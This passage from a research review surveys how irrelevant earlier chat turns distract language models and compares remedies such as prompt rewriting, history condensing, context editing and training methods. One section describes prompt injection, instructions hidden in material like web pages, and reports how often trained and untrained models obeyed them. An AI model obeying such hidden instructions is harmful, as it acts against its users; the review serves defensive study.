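| Follow many exact rules | A recipe must keep ten ingredients after the user adds one | GPT-5.4, 87.4 |
| Use the latest values | A price goes from 99 to 79 to 129 and back to 99 | Grok 4.5, 90.0 |
| Find the right objects | Choose plants by type, location and symptoms | Grok 4.5, 95.2 |
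| Hold back until conditions are met | List quarantine actions only after a formal order | Claude Opus 4.6, 64.8 |
| Work out what "it" means | "It" refers to a rule from a dozen turns ago, not the latest ticket | Grok 4.5, 78.0 |

These scores give partial credit for each requirement, weighted by importance. GPT-5.5 came first overall with 77.2 percent, followed by Grok 4.5 with 75.8 and Kimi K3 with 74.2. But GPT-5.5 met every requirement in only 41.1 percent of its replies, and no other model did better.

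This doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 fails in most long conversations. Ye and colleagues selected the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, and all 209 are in Chinese. The main results also don't include the same tasks without the irrelevant turns, so they can't show how much harm those turns did. Overlooking the cat is forgetting rather than distraction. The other two tasks are closer to distraction, because the model has to reject an outdated value in the price task and a more recent but irrelevant ticket in the "it" task.

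The price tasks also show context pollution. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 53.8 on tasks of this kind, partly because its earlier replies repeated old values that conflicted with the user's later changes. In a separate analysis, removing the models' earlier replies reduced such errors, but keeping them helped models recall details mentioned in passing, such as the cat.

Written reasoning raised overall scores by 7.1 to 14.0 points in all five models where it can be turned on or off. It helped least on tasks that require the model to hold back. Tencent's own Hy3, for example, improved by ten points overall but only from 57.1 to 57.6 on these tasks. In the quarantine example, the user offers screenshots and unsigned drafts, then asks for a list of actions because a director needs it. Reasoning may help a model track which conditions have been met without making it less likely to produce the list.

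### Irrelevant scenes and moral judgements

Most of these tests have a single right answer, but distractors can also affect judgements. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues put a short scene before a moral question. The scene was pleasant (a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and measured how much the scene shifted the probability of each answer.

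Some questions had a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver. Unpleasant scenes lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing that option by an average of 30 percentage points compared with no scene. Across the models, unpleasant scenes lowered the probability by at most nine points more than neutral scenes did, so most of Llama's drop came from the extra text itself rather than its unpleasantness.

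Tone mattered more when models judged other people's behaviour. After unpleasant scenes, Gemma-3-4B's probability of calling an everyday action "wrong" was 48 percentage points higher than with no scene and 53 points higher than after neutral scenes. For longer Reddit stories about personal conflict, the shifts had no consistent direction.

A shift in probability doesn't always change the model's first choice. It also isn't always clear that a scene is irrelevant. In the questions about what to do, the word "Later" joined the scene and the dilemma into one story. When Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing, it wrote that a bad experience with a roommate might affect what the user would do next, which is a sensible prediction about a person but doesn't answer the moral question.

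Reasoning didn't substantially reduce the effect for Qwen3-4B, though Shaw and colleagues tested this on only some of the scenes. GPT-4.1 shifted less than the small models, but the 27-billion-parameter Gemma was more sensitive than some smaller models, so size alone doesn't guarantee stability.

### Which distractors do stronger models resist?

How well a model ignores irrelevant text depends at least as much on the kind of text as on the model's general ability. The table combines these results with the earlier ones on leftover instructions and rejected ideas.

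| Irrelevant text | How well stronger models resist it | What the tests leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A stray sentence in a simple maths problem | Well | Whether this holds for harder problems |
| Unrelated earlier turns | Fairly well, with losses from under one point to about eight in *Reasoning Shift* | Why models with similar scores differ so much |
| Text that resembles the question | Often badly | Whether it does less harm in an earlier turn |
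| Outdated values and rejected ideas | Unevenly | How much of the failure is forgetting |
| Leftover instructions | Not reliably | Whether a model can drop them and still keep standing rules |
| Emotional scenes before moral questions | GPT-4.1 better than small models | How strong reasoning models respond |

The evidence on the newest models is incomplete. Hy-MultiTurn tested GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3, but its main results include no comparison without distractors. The tests of GPT-5.6 Luna covered distraction by its own earlier replies and by ideas the user had rejected. None of these studies compares these models with and without a long, unrelated history.

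Reasoning models are generally better at spotting a change of topic, but it's still unclear whether the reasoning itself keeps earlier turns from making their answers less accurate. A researcher could test this by putting unrelated chat in real earlier turns, setting the amount of reasoning at random, and comparing the accuracy of the final answers.

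## What reduces the influence of irrelevant history, and what does it cost?

Removing an old turn from the context window is the surest way to stop it from affecting an answer, but this also removes anything useful in that turn. Starting a new chat works well for a question that makes sense on its own. Software that condenses the history raises scores on many tasks but can lose details that later questions need. Training can teach a model to rely less on its own earlier mistakes, though researchers have mostly tried this on small models.

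### The same deletion can help or hurt

In the soup and tax conversation, a distracted model divides the tax by four and answers 2,000. The tax question itself contains the income and the rate, so if the application deletes the soup turns, the model loses only the misleading "four" and answers 8,000.

Suppose the user began the same chat by writing, "I've already paid 1,500 of this year's tax," and ends by asking how much is left to pay. The right answer is 6,500. If the application deletes all the earlier turns, the model will probably answer 8,000, and the user may not notice the mistake.

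A test made up only of questions like the first would give top marks to a program that deletes everything. A test made up only of questions like the second would favour one that deletes nothing. Let p be the share of questions for which the history is irrelevant, G the accuracy that deletion gains on those questions, and L the accuracy it loses on the rest. The overall change is

Δ = p × G − (1 − p) × L

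so deletion helps only if p is greater than L / (G + L). GPT-4o lost about 7 points after long unrelated chats in the test by Hankache and colleagues. If deletion won back those 7 points but cost 50 on questions that need the history, it would pay off only if more than 88 percent of questions were unrelated to what came before. In the real conversations that Huang and colleagues studied, only 36.4 percent of later user messages were self-contained. Deleting everything by default would therefore be a bad policy, even though it's the right choice for many individual questions.

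### What the user can do

A user often knows that the next question is unrelated to the earlier ones, while software has to guess. Opening a new chat recreates the no-history condition of the earlier experiments, so the losses in those experiments roughly indicate how much the user gains. The user then has to repeat any facts and standing rules that still matter. Stored notes from earlier chats may also still be present in the new one.

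A user who still needs facts from the old conversation can restate the whole request. This works better in a new chat, since restating everything at the end of the old one recovered only about half of the loss in the test by Laban and colleagues.

In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) doubt that users will resend everything with each message. Software could do it for them, but the team warns that this works badly when a conversation contains several tasks, because the model tends to answer the older requests again.

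### Telling the model what to ignore

The cheapest change to a prompt is an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, which gave Codex a modest gain on GSM-IC. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, proposed a more thorough method. The model first rewrites the prompt x without the irrelevant parts, and then answers from the rewritten version x′ alone:

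x′ = LLM(rewriting instruction, x)

y = LLM(x′)

In one problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, and Mary has three times as many and then adds 10 more. The prompt also mentions that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Llama-2-70B-chat included the books in its equation and answered that Mary had 328 pieces of candy. When it first rewrote the problem without Max, it correctly answered 25.

The main test used 200 trivia prompts in which the user suggested or rejected an answer, for example "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure."

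| What Llama-2-70B-chat read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The original prompt | 62.8% |
| The original prompt and an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7% |
| The original prompt and the rewritten one | 74.5% |
| The rewritten prompt only | 80.3% |
| The question with no opinion added | 82.0% |

Weston and Sukhbaatar found that rewriting the prompt to remove irrelevant text still gave two thirds of the improvement when the model could also see the original prompt. Their conclusion that the model must have no access to the irrelevant text is therefore stronger than their results support. On maths problems with an irrelevant sentence on the same topic, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7 to 61.3 percent, while an instruction to ignore such sentences didn't help consistently.

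Rewriting also removes useful hints. When the user's suggestion was right, the model did better with the original prompt than with the bare question, and rewriting removed this advantage. It also takes extra computation, and weaker models sometimes cut off long passages while copying them. The rewriting instructions were tailored to each test: in one, the model was told to remove opinions, and in the other, unrelated sentences. Developers of a real application wouldn't know in advance which kind of distractor to expect. The experiments used single prompts and a model that is now obsolete, so they don't show how well rewriting would work on a long chat today.

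In their 2024 study of noisy requests, Wang and colleagues tested a similar two-step method, which they call "re-pass". They tested the cleaning step only on speech recognition errors, character recognition errors, grammatical mistakes and typos, not on the unrelated exchanges whose harm the paper also measures. The instruction was to correct errors, so a well-written but unrelated exchange, such as one about a soup recipe, would presumably have passed through unchanged.

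The test shows that rewriting a clean prompt can lower accuracy. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 50.4 percent of the clean questions correctly, but only 46.6 percent after rewriting them itself and 45.1 percent after Llama-2-7B-Chat rewrote them. Rewriting by ChatGPT-3.5 caused no such drop, so the risk depends on which model rewrites the prompt.

### Condensing the history in the background

Software can also shorten the history automatically as the conversation grows. In MT-OSC, which Singh and colleagues developed at Oracle, a second model condenses the first four exchanges into one short user message and one short reply. It does this during the fifth exchange, so the user doesn't have to wait. From the sixth user message on, the chat model receives the condensed exchange and everything after it. Once three more exchanges have followed the condensed one, the second model condenses all four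 into one.

The second model's prompt includes examples of text to keep word for word, text to merge and turns to drop. A simple rule called the "Decider" skips condensing when the user has written more than 1,000 tokens in the four exchanges and the replies keep repeating the same new words. This rule matters for long documents, since the score for describing tables fell from 0.18 to 0.09 without it.

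The table shows averages for 13 chat models in conversations of at least six turns. The first three tasks are sharded, meaning the user reveals them piece by piece.

| Task | Full history | Condensed history |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 85% | 86% |
| Calling software functions | 67% | 74% |
| Programming | 76% | 81% |
| Sorting documents by a rule from the first message | 91% | 92% |
| Answering questions about a document from the first message | 8.67 out of 10 | 8.01 out of 10 |

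With Llama-3.3-70B as the chat model, condensing shortened the history by 19 to 72 percent on the tasks where it was active. The largest cut was in school maths, from 1,260 tokens to 354. Background condensing also uses tokens, but the total was still lower in longer conversations.

The document questions show what condensing can lose. All 13 models scored lower on them, probably because the condensed version of the document left out details the questions asked about. Singh and colleagues call the overall performance statistically indistinguishable from that with the full history (p = 0.118). But that test compares only ten task averages, so it could easily miss a real loss on one task. The headline averages for the 13 models also leave out the document questions, because a judge model rated those answers out of ten instead of marking them right or wrong. (The 100 conversations in this task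 come from only ten documents, so the size of the loss is uncertain.)

To test distraction, the team added one or two on-topic but useless messages. For example, after a request to factorise 7,890, the user remarks that some people enjoy decorations with prime factorisation patterns. Scores with the full history dropped by about 8 percent. Condensing the history then raised scores by about 7 points, compared with about 4 points without the added messages. So only about 3 of the 7 points seem to come from removing the distractors.

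Dropping the oldest turns did worse than either condensing the history or keeping all of it. On the function-calling task, GPT-4.1 scored 61.5 percent with the full history, 69.2 percent with condensing and 51.9 percent with only the last four exchanges. The test set has just over 50 conversations, so dropping old turns led to about five fewer right answers than keeping the full history.

A summary can also preserve the model's mistakes. In one conversation, the user says that Elvis drives west for five hours, and the model assumes a speed of 60 miles per hour and a distance of 300 miles. An ordinary summary put both figures in the user's message. MT-OSC kept them out of the user's message, but its version of the model's reply still included the 300 miles. The invented distance could affect later answers, as in the context pollution that Huang and colleagues describe.

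### Trimming by age and length

AI companies offer developers similar tools, such as compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary that the model writes. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can keep the most recent turns word for word and write their own summary instructions if the default summary omits something needed later.

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a more selective kind of deletion, which replaces the results of old tool calls, such as web searches, with placeholders. By default, it starts when the input passes 100,000 tokens, removes the oldest results first and keeps the last three. Another setting removes the model's old written reasoning. The server can normally reuse its earlier work on the unchanged beginning of a conversation, but after a deletion it has to reprocess everything from the edited point onward.

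Anthropic presents context editing partly as a way to remove irrelevant content that weakens the model's focus, but the default rules choose what to remove by age and type, not by relevance to the current question. These tools also start late, so a short conversation about two unrelated topics would never trigger them. OpenAI's *Compaction* sets the threshold at 200,000 tokens in its example, and Anthropic's automatic compaction requires at least 50,000. In the test by Hankache and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy had already fallen after about 4,000 tokens of unrelated chat.

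Developers can choose a better moment to compact the conversation themselves. Anthropic suggests compacting at natural boundaries, such as after a certain number of customer support tickets. A chatbot could also compact at each change of topic, if it could reliably detect the change.

The default summary instructions for one of Anthropic's tools suit an agent halfway through a long job. They describe the task as unfinished and list the user's preferences, past decisions and failed approaches as things to include, but they don't mention leaving out topics the user has finished with. Anthropic also advises against this tool for tasks that depend on precise recall of early details, such as the 1,500 in the tax example.

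### Training with competing instructions

The remedies so far change the model's input. Another approach is to train the model to use its input differently. Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, trained two IBM Granite models on a format that puts each instruction and each piece of data in a separate labelled block. An "execution block" then specifies which instruction to carry out and which data to use. The format marks its structure with six special tokens that ordinary text can't reproduce.

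The part most relevant to distraction is distractor augmentation. The team added one to three other instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data to an ordinary training example, but kept the execution block and the correct output the same. Suppose the context contains "summarize", "count the words" and "translate", and the execution block names the second. A model that follows the last instruction, or the most forceful one, gets a worse training score than one that checks the execution block.

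These variants made up only about 1 percent of the training tokens. The data also included 130,000 examples of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material such as a web page. On two tests of such attacks, the 8-billion-parameter model followed the hidden instructions in 0.02 and 3.1 percent of cases. A version trained with ordinary chat templates followed them in 96.3 and 52.8 percent. Shbita and colleagues didn't train a version without distractor augmentation, so we can't tell how much the augmentation contributed to the improvement.

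The format lengthens the input by about 7 to 15 percent. The larger model averaged 79.6 in maths, compared with 84.1 for the ordinary version. The smaller model lost about two points in maths, but its average over six areas of ability was unchanged.

For harmless distractors, the main results measure attention rather than accuracy. In one middle layer of the smaller model, the correct instruction received 87 percent of the attention given to all instructions, compared with 38 percent in the ordinary version. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ordinary version had never been trained to use the instruction named in an execution block.

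In a chat, the application would also have to fill in the execution block. For the tax question, it could point to the latest message alone. For "make it shorter", it would have to include the recipe, and it would have to keep a rule such as "always answer in French" in force throughout. The format clearly marks which text the model should act on, but someone still has to choose that text. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to resist leftover instructions without such marking, and saw a much smaller gain for text in an earlier turn.

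### Training against earlier wrong answers

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the model's own past replies. It defines contextual inertia as a tendency to stick to earlier reasoning even after the user has corrected it or added new facts. In one example, a traveller in a hurry changes the budget, and the model adapts its old ride-hailing plan by suggesting the traveller search for a carpool, which takes time the traveller doesn't have.

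The team used GPT-4o to compare each final answer with the reply before it. The two were usually very similar, whether the final answer was right or wrong. GPT-4o also traced roughly 70 to 90 percent of wrong final answers to earlier replies. The share is probably lower in ordinary use, because the team looked only at tasks the model could usually solve from a single message, which excluded many errors caused by the difficulty of the task.

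Their training method uses the model's answer to a complete request as a guide. They collected conversations in which the model did worse than when it received all the facts in one message, and had it write several final answers to each. The reward for an answer m of N tokens is

R = V + α × S

S = [Πₜ P₀(mₜ | full request, m₁ … mₜ₋₁)]^(1/N)

V is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. S measures how likely the original model would be to write the same answer after reading the full request in one message. It equals 1 divided by the perplexity, so an answer with a perplexity of 1.25 has an S of 0.8. α is 1 divided by the number of answers in the group. With eight answers, S adds 0.1 to the reward in this example, so correctness is by far the larger part.

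The table gives the average score on three tests. In two, the user gives a maths or programming task in pieces, and in the third, the user corrects wrong numbers in a maths problem.

| Model | Before training | Reward for correctness only | Reward with S added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.9 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 47.3 | 49.8 |

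Most of the improvement came from the reward for correct answers, and S added between 1.7 and 5.3 points. S may be more valuable where nobody can check answers automatically, since training with S alone worked about as well as the full method. Programming scores also rose, even though the training data contained only maths.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the models had just learned to ignore their history. After training, final answers still resembled the previous reply when the history was good, but less so when it was bad. On a task that requires summarising long documents over several turns, three models improved and Qwen2.5-7B stayed about the same. Llama-3.1-8B's score on maths conversations rose from 44.3 to 65.4 percent, but its maths score on single messages fell from 78.2 to 75.4 percent, and its maths conversations used 17 percent more tokens.

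These conversations all stay on their original task, so the results suggest that a model can learn to drop its own wrong answers, but not that it would ignore unrelated history, such as a soup recipe when the user asks about tax.

### Copying out the turns that matter

In *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking*, Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026) train a model to find the relevant turns before it answers. The model copies the earlier messages it needs, word for word, into its written reasoning and then works from them. For example, when a spa customer asks whether a membership discount applies, the model copies the turns that give the customer's membership level, the price of the treatment and the branch that offers it.

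To create training data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked the smallest set of turns needed for each answer. Qwen2.5-7B learned from these examples and then from rewards for the right format, a good answer and an accurate choice of turns. If H is the correct set of turns and Ĥ the set the model copied, the reward for its choice is

R = 2.5 × |Ĥ ∩ H| / |Ĥ ∪ H| − 1.25

The fraction is the number of turns that the answer depends on and the model copies, divided by the number that meet either condition. If the answer depends on two turns, the model earns 1.25 for copying exactly those two, and 0 for copying only one of them or for copying both plus two irrelevant ones. The reward therefore penalises both ignoring too much and keeping too much. But the fraction is 0/0, and so undefined, when a question needs no earlier turns and the model correctly copies none, as should happen after a complete change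 of subject.

The choice of training conversations may also favour easy links. A conversation qualified if at least one earlier turn scored above 0.6 on

score = 0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × e^(−0.15d)

where d is the distance in turns. At a distance of ten turns, the similarity in meaning has to exceed about 0.85. A passing mention of cat hair would hardly qualify for a later question about flowers, though it could decide which flowers are safe.

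On the team's own test of long conversations, the trained model had an F1 score of 78.4, compared with 75.0 for the best of six other methods. It also answered faster, in 9.1 seconds on average compared with 10.5. The comparison doesn't include the same model reading the full history, so it's unclear how much copying improves on ordinary chat. When used as a prompting method for commercial models, copying raised accuracy by 1.7 to 2.7 points in conversations of 24 turns or more.

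Leaving out a needed turn caused many more errors than copying an unnecessary one. In 32-turn conversations, 35.9 percent of the errors involved a missing turn and 6.1 percent involved an extra one. The full history also stays in the context window while the model answers, so the turns it doesn't copy can still distract it.

### Which studies test both sides?

| Remedy | Does the test include text to ignore? | Does it include history the model needs? |
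|---|---|---|
| System 2 Attention | Yes, opinions and stray sentences | No, only single prompts |
| MT-OSC | Yes, useless messages on the same topic | Yes, including early rules and documents |
| LLMON | Yes, mainly hidden instructions | Not as a separate test |
| Training against contextual inertia | Yes, but only the model's own wrong replies | Yes, good replies and long documents |
| Self-recall | Yes, it counts unnecessary turns | Yes, it counts missing turns |

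MT-OSC's test with added messages most closely resembles the problem in a real chat, because the model has to combine several relevant turns and ignore others. But a single accuracy score can't show whether the model failed to combine the relevant turns or failed to ignore the rest. The self-recall study separates these errors, but by checking which turns the model copied rather than which ones influenced its answer.

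The tax example suggests a test that would tell them apart. A researcher could run the conversation in four versions, with and without the soup turns and with and without the message about having paid 1,500, and ask each time how much tax is left to pay. The right answer is 8,000 without the payment message and 6,500 with it. A program that deletes all history would answer 8,000 every time, while a distracted model would make mistakes mainly when the soup turns were included.
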